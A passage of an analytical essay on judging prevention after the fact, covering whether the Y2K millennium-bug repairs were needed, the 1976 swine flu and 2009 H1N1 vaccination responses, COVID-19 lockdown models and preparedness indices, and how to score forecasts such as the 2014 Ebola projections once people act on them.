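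This is unusually good evidence because Anderson published it on 11 December 1999, before he could know that the New Year would be quiet. But it covers only what the university did for itself. Some of its systems, including all the major equipment with a date fault, would have failed without software patches that the manufacturers had already supplied. The audit therefore shows that Cambridge gained little from its own search, but not that it would have been fine if the manufacturers had also done nothing.

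Anderson also doubted the worst predictions because there was evidence that firms could survive the loss of their computers. Computer companies had long sponsored papers claiming that an average firm could not last long without them. But when an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate destroyed the systems of hundreds of London firms in the early 1990s, some banks could not reach their data for days, yet nobody reported any firm going out of business. The bombing is a good comparison for the loss of a machine but a weaker one for a date fault, because a firm can run the same program on another computer after a bombing, whereas a date fault would also be in the copy of the program.

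Anderson did not think large date-dependent systems were safe either. In 1986 he worked at a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. The bank's head of computer security pointed out that 180-day deposits would start to fail 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally ordinary current accounts. The directors refused to consider this, and the bank later spent a fortune on the repair. So Thomas and Anderson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most of Thomas's work was for very large organisations, whereas Cambridge was in effect a collection of small ones.

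### Embedded chips

The most frightening predictions were about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps, hospital machines and power stations. Owners could not reprogram most of these chips, so they would have had to replace the device. Thomas cites a British government brochure which estimated that the world had around 7 billion embedded systems in 1996, about 5% of which failed tests for the bug.

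In late 1998 and early 1999, experts still expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, test results had lowered the prediction to 0.001%. Out of 7 billion chips, that is a fall from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000. Repairs cannot explain the drop, because people would have had to find and replace 1,999 of every 2,000 faulty chips in about a year. The earlier estimate was wrong, and nearly all the chips it counted as faulty had been harmless all along.

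Most embedded systems did not use the date. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort from the White House, gave lifts as a favourite example in the interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000). Two or three years earlier, he said, everyone had assumed that lifts were at risk, but about a year of testing showed that they had no problem. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 had some function involving dates. About three of those 83 (4%) had a fault.

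Three bad controllers can still matter, since Kraft would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor. Thomas quotes another case, at an aluminium plant whose controllers counted down the days of the year by subtracting from 366. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the result was zero, which the program could not handle. The system shut down at once and damaged the plant's equipment. A sister plant ran the same software, but its staff heard the news in time to switch to manual control and saved millions of dollars. This was a leap-year fault, not the millennium bug, but it shows that a date error in an industrial controller could do real damage. Koskinen similarly described runway lights whose chips were harmless but whose cycle was controlled by a computer that depended on the date.

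Engineers had to find the few control systems that used dates. Once they had, hardly anyone needed to worry about the rest. Testers found before January 2000 that the fear of mass chip failure was a false alarm, so in this case nobody had to infer it from the quiet outcome.

### Countries and firms that did little

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in newspaper articles in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes the fullest case that most of the money was wasted. Quiggin favoured "fix on failure", which means repairing a fault only after it causes trouble, as people do with most software bugs. He would have made an exception for a few systems that an organisation cannot do without, even briefly, such as an aircraft's navigation computer.

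The main evidence comes from comparison groups that started late or did little to prepare. Italy's official committee on the bug did not meet until February 1999, and with months to go its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern European countries, in Quiggin's account, ignored it almost entirely. In an April 1999 survey, 28% of small American firms with some exposure to the problem said they did not intend to do anything about it. Many schools also did little.

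Officials expected these groups to suffer. Taskforce 2000, a British campaign body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The US Commerce Department's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, from November 1999, found continuing concern about health care, local government, small business and education. Koskinen's big concern that month was organisations that had decided to fix problems as they occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999). The unprepared had few serious problems when the New Year came.

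This prediction was made publicly and it failed, which counts heavily against the idea that unrepaired systems would collapse wherever they were. Defenders of the repairs have offered several explanations, some better than others.

One explanation is that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries turned out to use analogue controls, with gauges instead of digital readouts. Such controls don't use dates, so the bug couldn't affect them. Quiggin calls the argument absurd for a rich country like Italy, where computers were everywhere, and adds that the supposed danger lay in old mainframe programs, so less advanced users should have fared worse. Quiggin is right about Italy, but the argument does work for the poorest countries and for much of Eastern Europe's infrastructure. Their experience is therefore little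 evidence of what would have happened in New York or London without preparation.

Italy did do some preparation. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded under United Nations auspices, compared countries' spending per telephone line, as a rough way of allowing for how much technology each had. Its index ran from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Thomas quotes the centre's figures of $195 for the United States and $97 for Italy, but these cover 1999 only. International Data Corporation, which supplied them, put total American spending at $134 billion, or nearly $780 per line. If Italy did almost all its work in 1999, it spent about an eighth as much per line as the United States. Comparing the two countries therefore means comparing a lot of prevention with a little, and Italy probably spent between an eighth and a half as much per line.

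An eighth of the money may have bought much more than an eighth of the repairs. In 1996, repairing a line of code on a business mainframe cost $1 to $2, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few pennies because automatic tools had become very good at the job. Latecomers also knew by then that they did not need to check lifts, and chemical companies had an official brochure that listed the systems at risk. According to the Senate committee, outsiders may have underestimated how much repair work was done in the last two months of 1999.

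Quiggin has two answers to this. First, borrowed knowledge could not have helped much if, as the official story had it, a vast number of devices each needed a detailed check. That is a fair objection to the story about embedded chips but not to the one about software, where tools did the checking. Second, if Italy could borrow so successfully, Australia should have done the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. As advice to one medium-sized country, this looks right in hindsight. But it was a gamble at the time, given what experts expected to happen to prices, and not every country could have taken it, because somebody had to pay for the tools and find out whether lifts were affected. The largest organisations could not have taken it at all. American federal agencies started coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems in the middle of 1999.

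Those who prepared also protected some who didn't, as vaccinated children protect an unvaccinated classmate. The Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated the multinational companies, which repaired their own plants abroad and pushed their host countries to prepare. This helps to explain why Italian factories and banks kept working, but it hardly explains why Italian shops and schools did.

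For small organisations, the more important protection came from software suppliers. A shop that did nothing about the bug was usually running someone else's program, and the company that wrote it had often issued a free upgrade. The Senate committee's list of incidents includes a few small firms that had not installed theirs. A trucking company in Portland lost access to all its accounting information. Merchants who had skipped a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged customers twice for the same purchase. These firms are the closest examples of what small businesses would have faced if suppliers had done nothing, and their problems were much worse than a wrong date on an invoice. Fix on failure worked for small firms partly because suppliers had already written the repairs, which let these firms recover quickly.

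Some countries and companies set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year. Going back 28 years keeps the days of the week right. Others worked manually over the New Year or kept extra staff on duty in case of problems. The Senate committee rightly cites these measures as one reason the unprepared did better than expected. But most of this was fix on failure with a little forethought, and it was cheap, so it supports Quiggin's case more than it weakens it. Setting a clock back only postpones the permanent repair, however, and doesn't work for a bank that has to put the right date on its transactions.

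The remaining possibility is that the unprepared had many failures and kept quiet about them. Organisations had little reason to publicise faults they had fixed. The President's Council, which Koskinen chaired, noted that over 70% of companies in surveys had reported glitches before the end of 1999, and that the public had heard of almost none of them. Quiggin replies that if small firms had many faults and repaired them so fast that nobody noticed, then fix on failure worked for them. Hidden faults would show that the bug was common, but Quiggin's answer holds because a fault that firms can hide from their customers can't have done them much damage.

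In January 2000 Koskinen conceded part of the point, saying that many people had made ad hoc repairs at the end and seemed to have got through it well. Quiggin's *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, goes further, stating that the American government's report concluded that fix on failure had been the right approach for small businesses. But in the passage that the 2005 article quotes, the President's Council said only that most faults could be fixed without inconveniencing people. Quiggin inferred the endorsement of fix on failure from that passage, though the inference is reasonable.

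Quiggin also argued that people could have known by the middle of 1999 that the bug was a false alarm. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed by then, so the estimate implied that none would fail in 2000 either. But people were repairing systems throughout, starting with the ones that would fail first. The lack of critical failures in 1999 was therefore good evidence about organisations that had done no repairs, but much weaker evidence about a bank halfway through its repairs.

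### Faults that got through

The Senate committee listed many pages of incidents. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, made $50 million in payments a day late. In Russia, a boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost their heating. The committee also listed more problems in Italy than the country's reputation for escaping trouble would suggest: automated systems failed at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari erased its data for 1999, and twenty small-town governments had various problems. In France, the committee recorded malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses.

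The committee could not verify each incident or confirm that the bug had caused it. The list includes trouble with Minneapolis's emergency telephone line on 30 January, but gives a system upgrade as the cause. Some of the harm came from the repairs. A software update meant to deal with the bug filled the government listings in Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors. The Pentagon was unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas attributes to a botched fix.

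The list, however, must leave out many incidents. On the international centre's website, 32 countries, including Great Britain, officially reported no incidents, while reliable news services were reporting many in the same countries.

A computer at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield got women's ages wrong from 4 January. The hospital used a blood test to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and the result depended heavily on her age. By the time staff discovered the error on 24 May, they had tested about 4,000 women and wrongly told 154 of them that they were at low risk. Herbert (2000), in *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, reported that Debra Royston's risk went from 1 in 570 to 1 in 150 when the hospital recalculated it. Royston then had to decide, later in pregnancy than she should have, whether to have a further test that might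 cause a miscarriage.

An official inquiry, covered by The Independent in *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, found that four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions. It also found that the service's earlier success had made staff overconfident. They had noticed that the results looked odd but assumed that the mix of women being screened had changed.

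Sheffield is the best argument against fix on failure as a general rule, because the method depends on somebody noticing the failure. People notice a jammed door or a dead cash register within minutes, but this program kept producing numbers that looked reasonable, and only about 4% of the women were wrongly given a low-risk result. Even a small organisation that is right to ignore the date on its fax machine may be wrong to ignore the one in a medical calculation.

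Most organisations that had failures recovered within hours or days, but they had missed only one or two faults and had programmers free to fix them. A bank that had repaired nothing would have faced hundreds of faults at about the same time, some of them already corrupting the records it needed to fix the others.

### Different answers for different systems

The millennium bug was a real danger to large systems that depend on dates, such as those of banks, benefit agencies and card networks, and repairs removed most of that danger. It was certain from the arithmetic what the faulty code would do, and tests with clocks set forward confirmed it. Los Angeles County checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped without repairs. These organisations could not have waited, because their repairs took years.

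The size of the disaster they avoided is much less certain. Koskinen said that without the work of the last two years the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and "the world as we knew it would end". He had run the programme, and there is no comparison group for checking his claim, because no major bank is known to have left its systems alone. Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on the bug, cited heavy spending by private companies as proof, saying their boards would never have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). This argument is weak, because managers who expect blame for a failure but not for overspending have good reason to overspend.

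For most small organisations, fixing systems only after they failed would have been enough, provided that their suppliers did the repairs and somebody checked the few calculations that could go wrong unnoticed. The campaigns that urged every small firm to hire an expert were mostly a mistake.

The hardest systems to judge are the ordinary, non-critical ones inside large organisations, which probably accounted for a good share of the spending. Neither side has much evidence about them. Quiggin thinks that fixing them only when they failed would have been enough for the vast majority. Cambridge's experience supports this, but Cambridge was unusually decentralised, and one university is a small sample. Quiggin's broader claim that most of the spending was wasted depends on these systems, and nobody has ever added them up. Australia accounted for its programme in a 17-page report that did not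 try to compare costs and benefits.

### Why both sides still claim to have been right

In the essay written 25 years on, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind. One reason is that both sides had forecast the same outcome. By late 1999 the American government was predicting that the repairs would prevent major failures, while Quiggin was predicting that there would be none even without the repairs. The quiet New Year matched both forecasts. It proved wrong only the people who had expected civilisation to collapse and those who had told travellers to stay out of Italy.

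The other reason is that people judge the bug by the systems they happened to know. In the comments beneath the essay, an engineer who had worked on medical laboratory software describes faults that would have affected pathology tests across Queensland, and says perishable samples would have piled up if the machines had stopped. Quiggin was then on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had been told to check even its microwave ovens. Quiggin replies that the programmers are confirming the essay's argument that the work was vital in some places and wasted in others, though some of them still disagree.

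A proper evaluation in 2000 might have settled more of this, while the records were fresh and the unrepaired systems were still running. But the Senate committee disbanded on 29 February and the international centre was due to close the next day, twelve weeks before the error in Sheffield came to light.

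## What do epidemics show about judging prevention?

In January 1976 thousands of recruits arrived at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and many soon had fevers and coughs. Most of the influenza in the camp was that winter's ordinary strain, but laboratories found a swine flu virus in samples from five soldiers, one of whom had died after refusing to go to hospital and joining an overnight hike. The virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic (worldwide epidemic), which killed at least 20 million people. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American before the next winter. By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and no swine flu epidemic had occurred.

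### Why nobody can credit the swine flu vaccine

The vaccine did not prevent a swine flu epidemic, because the virus infected perhaps 230 recruits and then died out months before the injections began on 1 October. This is easy to check, unlike many claims about what prevention achieved against the millennium bug. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006) report in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* that the last soldier known to have had the virus entered hospital on 9 February. Army doctors took blood from 39 new recruits in late February and again five weeks later, and found no sign that any of them had caught swine flu in between. Outside the camp, doctors found only the ordinary strain.

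The vaccine seems unlikely to be the reason the virus did not return in the autumn. A return was possible, since in 1918 there was also a lull between the first outbreaks in spring and the great wave at the end of summer. But the programme reached only about a fifth of Americans, which left some 170 million people for the virus to infect, and its planners had assumed all along that partial vaccination would not stop an epidemic. Most other countries had no mass vaccination, and they had no swine flu epidemic either.

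The outbreak may have died out because the virus spread poorly. An epidemic grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, a review of published figures, gives 1.2 for Fort Dix, where recruits slept in crowded barracks in freezing weather. That is barely enough to keep an outbreak going, and the figure was probably below one in ordinary towns. Gaydos and colleagues add that the camp kept new recruits apart from other people, and that competition from the ordinary strain may have helped drive out the new one.

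The vaccine did harm some of the people who received it, by causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills. The CDC, the American public health agency that ran the programme, puts the risk at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated (*Historical Vaccine Concerns*). *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives the number vaccinated as 45 million, so there were probably around 450 extra cases. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

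### Was it a bad decision or an unlucky one?

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked two Harvard professors to find out what the government could learn from the swine flu affair. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the meeting of 10 March 1976 at which the government's expert advisers agreed that the country should make a vaccine and plan to use it. Most of the experts seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but none of them gave a number aloud. The memorandum sent to the president three days later used the phrase "strong possibility".

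At those odds a quiet winter was always the likeliest outcome, so it proved neither the experts nor the decision wrong. The memorandum said that the 1918 virus had killed more than 400 of every 100,000 Americans. Suppose a new pandemic would have been a tenth as deadly, killing 40 in every 100,000, and that the vaccine worked perfectly:

| Chance of a pandemic | Expected lives saved per 100,000 vaccinated | Extra cases of Guillain-Barré per 100,000 |
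|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 1 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 0.08 | 1 |

At the odds of a pandemic that most of the experts gave in March, vaccinating everyone was a reasonable gamble, even counting a side effect that nobody then foresaw. By October, almost eight months had passed without another outbreak, so the chance of a pandemic must have been far lower. At some point towards the bottom of the table, the injections do more harm than good.

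The most useful criticism is that the plan stayed the same when the facts changed in the months after March. David Sencer, the head of CDC, had presented manufacturing the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Manufacturing was urgent because drug companies grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next winter's supply, and were about to slaughter the roosters. But injection could have waited. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered, and Neustadt and Fineberg regard this as the great missed opportunity. They suggest that Sencer could have made vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Ford had announced the plan without conditions, so he had no occasion to reconsider it.

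They also describe how one adviser, Reuel Stallones, summed up the meeting's reasoning. There could be a programme or not, and a pandemic or not, and of the four combinations only a pandemic without a programme would harm public health. On that view vaccination could not be a mistake. The 450 or so people with Guillain-Barré fall under a programme without a pandemic, one of the three combinations in which the reasoning counted no harm.

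Waiting was also risky. Sencer's staff pointed out that an injection takes two weeks to protect anyone, and that flu could spread through a city in that time and then across the country by plane. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended watching and waiting in April 1976. That advice now looks wise, but Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, argues that it would have failed in a real pandemic. In 1957 and 1968 flu had gone from discovery to its peak in less than six months, and the WHO's system for detecting new outbreaks had large gaps. Countries that waited for a second outbreak before making any vaccine could not have delivered it in time.

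Dehner also shows that the WHO's experts had little choice, because hardly any country outside the United States could have made enough vaccine. D. A. Henderson, who led the WHO's campaign against smallpox, later wrote that the decision might look sound in retrospect but had been "borne of necessity". Because the virus didn't spread that winter, the American plan looked foolish and the WHO's looked prudent, though the WHO's plan would have worked out badly if the virus had spread.

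Making the vaccine and holding it back until a second outbreak seems better than either plan, but it would have worked only if people could be vaccinated quickly. State officials who had doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months, but they never had to try. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had insisted on immediate vaccination. Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he still defended it as the best that science could offer in an unprecedented situation.

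### The pandemic of 2009

In the spring of 2009 a new H1N1 flu appeared in Mexico and the United States, and this one did spread round the world. The WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. A year later the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) concluded that the WHO had "vastly overrated" the pandemic's seriousness and that governments had wasted large sums of public money (PACE, 2010). Paul Flynn, the British politician who wrote the assembly's report, called it "a pandemic that never really was" (PharmTech, *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic*).

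The WHO had meanwhile asked outside experts to review its conduct, in a committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 affair. In its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the committee found no evidence of malfeasance but listed many failings. One WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on how widely a disease had spread. The WHO then changed the page without explanation, and critics suspected it had altered the definition to suit the event. The WHO also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over. It then emerged that five of them and an outside adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest.

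Some critics believed the WHO had hurried to declare a pandemic so that drug companies could sell vaccine. The committee had free access to internal documents and found nothing to support this. It thought the WHO had, if anything, delayed.

The committee said that critics alleging exaggeration could reasonably use only what people knew at the time. The early figures were frightening. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August an American advisory council described a scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 people could die in the United States. The middle of that range turned out to be about five times too high, which implies a real toll of around 12,000.

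The committee's standard is fair, but it doesn't justify every reading of the early numbers. The Mexican patients were ill enough to be in hospital, and nobody knew how many others had stayed at home with a mild fever. Doctors usually notice the worst cases of a new disease first, so early estimates of its severity tend to be too high. Officials could have known that in 2009 and said so more clearly. They also had reason for concern that a total of 12,000 deaths doesn't show. About 87% of the Americans who died were under 65, and the risk of death for working-age adults was twelve times that of an ordinary flu season.

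Gigerenzer listed the 2009 pandemic among the exaggerated scares, and Boudry objected that the outcome may have been mild because of what governments did. The best evidence against this is that the vast majority of people who fell ill did not need hospital treatment. A vaccination campaign can reduce the number of people who catch a virus, but it doesn't make the virus milder in those who catch it anyway. The committee said that stopping the spread had never been feasible, because the virus reached several countries within days. Vaccines and antiviral drugs presumably saved some lives, but they can't account for most of the difference between what officials feared and what happened. Fineberg explained the outcome by saying "We were lucky this time".

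The committee did not examine whether the response was worth the money, so it left PACE's complaint about waste largely unanswered. Officials could have been right to worry in June 2009 even if governments bought too much vaccine.

### How many deaths did the lockdowns prevent?

COVID-19 killed millions of people despite everything governments did, showing that the danger was real. People argue about how many more would have died if governments had done less.

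The best-known estimate, published in *Nature* in 2020, comes from Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London. They concluded that measures against the virus had prevented about 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 European countries by early May 2020, as *The coronavirus response* recounts. They also estimated that lockdown alone had cut transmission by 81%.

*A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies* explains that the team started from deaths because case counts were less reliable. They used the usual delay between infection and death to work back from each day's deaths to the infections some weeks before. From those infections they calculated the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. They assumed that R changed only when a government introduced one of five measures, such as closing schools or banning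 public events. They then estimated how many people would have died if R had stayed at its initial value, and subtracted the actual deaths.

The answer is so large because infections multiply. If R is 4, then 100 infected people lead to about 100,000 new infections in the fifth round of transmission. Cut R by 81%, to 0.76, and the fifth round has about 25. (In reality the larger number would grow more slowly once the virus began to run out of people to infect.)

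The estimate that 3.1 million more people would have died in Europe has the same weakness as the simulation of a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which nobody reacts as the ozone disappears. It assumes that everyone would have kept shaking hands and going to the pub while the hospitals filled up. In reality, people would have stayed at home whatever the law said. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to what the virus could have done to a population that ignored it, but it overstates what the lockdowns achieved. The Belgian state nevertheless used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

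Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected instead that R falls during any epidemic, even if nobody does anything, because fewer people remain to be infected. They are right, but the effect was far too small to matter that spring. R would fall from 3 to 1 this way only after two-thirds of the population had been infected, and a national antibody survey in Spain, one of the worst-hit countries, found that only about 5% of people had been. Kuhbandner and Homburg also mention voluntary changes in behaviour, which are much harder to dismiss.

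Other critics examined the model itself. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues ran simulations with the original computer code and argued in *Nature* in 2020 that the model could not reliably separate the effects of the measures. Governments had introduced them within days of each other, so several explanations fitted the same fall in deaths. In 2021 Vincent Chin and colleagues compared the model with another from Imperial College, which used data on people's movements. In that second model, lockdown appeared to have made little or no difference, because R was usually very low by the time it began. In a published reply to Soltesz, Flaxman's team stood by their conclusion that lockdown had a large effect.

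These critics undermined the claim that lockdown, rather than the earlier measures or people's own caution, deserved most of the credit for slowing the virus. They did not show that Europe would have been fine without any change in behaviour, and Soltesz and colleagues accepted that the measures had helped. A government deciding what to do next time needs to know how much lockdown added, because a ban on large events costs much less than closing nearly everything.

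### One week in March

The same disagreement applies to an estimate by Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry. In November 2025 the inquiry used a model's results to report that if the country had locked down on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England in the first wave, roughly half the total.

To estimate how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented, the model needs an accurate growth rate for infections just before lockdown. If the epidemic shrinks at the same rate after lockdown whenever the lockdown begins, total deaths depend mainly on how many people are already infected on the first day. Starting a week earlier then halves deaths if infections would have doubled once during that week, and prevents three-quarters of them if infections would have doubled twice. It prevents hardly any if people had already cut their contacts so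 much that infections had stopped growing.

The government began advising people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March, so behaviour was already changing quickly in the week before the lockdown. The statistician Simon Wood, also working back from daily deaths, had estimated that fatal infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. If he is right, the inquiry's figure is much too high. Both estimates infer the timing of infections from deaths that happened weeks later, and a small change in the assumed delay between infection and death can move the peak from before 23 March to after it. The claim that acting earlier would have saved lives is better supported than the figure of 23,000, because infections were certainly growing fast at the beginning of March.

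Comparing Sweden with countries that locked down can't replace this modelling, because it compares two kinds of prevention and doesn't show what happens with none. Sweden never ordered people to stay at home, but its government banned large gatherings and Swedes changed their habits. Its first wave still subsided, which opponents of lockdown take as proof that lockdowns were unnecessary. Supporters reply that Sweden had many more deaths that spring than Norway or Denmark, the countries most like it.

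Adding more countries helps less than one might expect. Stokes, Turner and colleagues (2022) examined 130 countries in *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*. They acknowledge that people change their behaviour without orders and that nobody has a definitive method. Governments also tend to impose the strictest measures when deaths are about to rise steeply, so strict measures can appear alongside many deaths even if they work.

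### Did preparedness help?

In October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of how well countries had prepared for epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had some of the highest death tolls in the rich world.

Early analyses suggested that the ranking was worthless. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between a country's score and either the speed with which it detected the virus or its death rate. In Europe the scores even seemed to point the wrong way. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom at several dates:

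| Date | Correlation between a higher score and deaths per person |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 (better prepared, more deaths) |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 (better prepared, fewer deaths) |

In the first wave the virus struck well-connected western countries, which tended to score highly on the index. Eastern Europe largely escaped until the following winter and then suffered badly. Judgments of the index made in the summer of 2020 were therefore based mostly on where the virus had arrived first. The later figure is also hard to interpret, because countries with higher scores are richer and many of them vaccinated more of their people.

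Another reason for the early results is that countries without good laboratories and records miss many COVID-19 deaths that better-equipped countries would count. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) compares death rates 300 days after each country's first case. Reported deaths showed no sign that preparedness protected anyone. After corrections for missing data and for age (rich countries have more old people, whom the virus was much more likely to kill), each 10% rise in the index went with a death rate about 10% lower. The margin of error runs from no effect to about 20% lower, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

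In a reversal of the preparedness paradox, preparedness made the harm look larger here because prepared countries detected more of it. The civilisation in Kind's story that searches for asteroids would likewise seem to face more danger if outsiders judged it by the number of asteroids it reports. Researchers can avoid this problem by using excess deaths, the number of deaths above what is expected in a normal year, because that count doesn't depend on whether patients were tested.

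Even with better data, preparedness explains only part of what happened. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the differences between countries as incompletely explained. An index can record that a country has laboratories and a plan, but not whether its leaders will use them or whether the plan is good. The inquiry found, in a 2024 report quoted by Marginal Revolution, that Britain's plan was mainly for coping with the effects of a pandemic rather than stopping its spread. Britain's experience is therefore a poor test of preparing to prevent a pandemic.

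### What repetition makes possible

Epidemics recur, and countries respond to them at different times, so investigators can make comparisons that the millennium bug did not allow. The bug arrived once, on a date everyone knew, and most countries had finished any preparations by then.

After the vaccine scare of 1976, researchers could not tell from one season whether Guillain-Barré syndrome was a danger of flu vaccines in general or of that vaccine in particular. But people get flu vaccines every year, and researchers kept watching. They have since ruled out a risk as high as that of 1976 for later flu vaccines, according to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*. Measles came back where parents had stopped vaccinating, which showed that the disease was still a danger without the vaccine.

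COVID-19 came in waves, so researchers could look beyond March 2020 when judging preventive measures. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, note that countries acted at such similar times in the first wave that the effects of their measures are difficult to identify. They studied a longer period in 169 countries, comparing each country that adopted a measure with a weighted mixture of countries that had not yet done so. They found no consistent reduction in deaths from any single restriction, but they did detect the effect of vaccination using the same method.

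That contrast doesn't prove that the restrictions failed. The effect of prevention is much easier to see when it depends on something that has to be delivered, such as a vaccine. People can begin to avoid each other before a government orders it, which blurs when a restriction takes effect, but nobody can be vaccinated before the vaccine arrives. Vaccine supplies also reached countries at different times for reasons that had little to do with how many people were dying there.

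Repeated epidemics provide limited evidence, though, because severe pandemics are rare and each involves a different virus and population. Fineberg's committee warned that the four flu pandemics between 1918 and 2009 are too few to show that pandemics are getting milder. Later waves of the same epidemic also differ from the first, because by then many people have some immunity and people have heard the warnings. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, as with COVID-19, people were already acting on the forecasts while forecasters waited to see whether they would come true.

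## How can a warning be scored once people have acted on it?

A warning usually contains two claims, even if the forecaster states only one: how likely the harm is if nobody acts, and how likely it is if people do. The outcome can test only one of them, because people either act or they don't. A scoring method that ignores this will rate forecasters lower whenever people act on their warnings.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a flood if a town leaves its levee alone, and a 10% chance if the town repairs it. The town repairs the levee and no flood comes. A common way to score a forecast is to count a flood as 1 and no flood as 0, then square the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

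| Claim | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of a flood, whatever the town does | No flood | 0.64 |
| 10% chance if the town repairs the levee | Repaired, no flood | 0.01 |
| 80% chance if it does not | Nobody knows | No score |

The score of 0.64 is wrong because the forecaster's 80% chance of failure applied to the levee without repairs. The correct score is 0.01, but that doesn't show that the warning was right, because a sceptic who put the risk at 10% with or without repairs would get the same score. The two disagree only about how likely the levee was to fail without repairs, and nobody saw what would have happened in that case.

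The mistaken score also gives forecasters a reason to mislead people. If the forecaster thinks the town is 90% likely to do the repairs, the overall chance of a flood is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80%, or 17%. A forecaster who wanted the best score would announce 17%, and a town that heard so low a figure might skip the repairs.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by making conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if people do or don't take a stated action. The most famous forecast of the 2014 Ebola epidemic was conditional, though few people read it that way.

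### The Ebola forecast of 2014

By the end of August 2014 the WHO had counted 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa. In late September the CDC published two forecasts for Liberia and Sierra Leone in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014). In the first, the two countries would report about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody stepped up the response and people did not change their behaviour. The researchers suspected that officials were missing three in every five cases, so they multiplied by 2.5 to estimate a true total of 1.4 million. In the second, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if, by late December, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places where they would infect few people. The researchers added that the aid already promised made the higher figures "very unlikely".

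Officials had counted about 21,000 cases by mid-January 2015. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives the final count as 28,610 cases and 11,308 deaths. The Salt Lake Tribune's profile of Martin Meltzer, *CDC's top disease modeler courts controversy* (2015), described the forecast of 1.4 million cases as 65 times worse than what happened, but that compares an estimate of all cases with a count of reported ones. It is fairer to compare the 21,000 with the forecast of 550,000 reported cases, which was still about 26 times too high. People disagree about how much of that gap the response explains.

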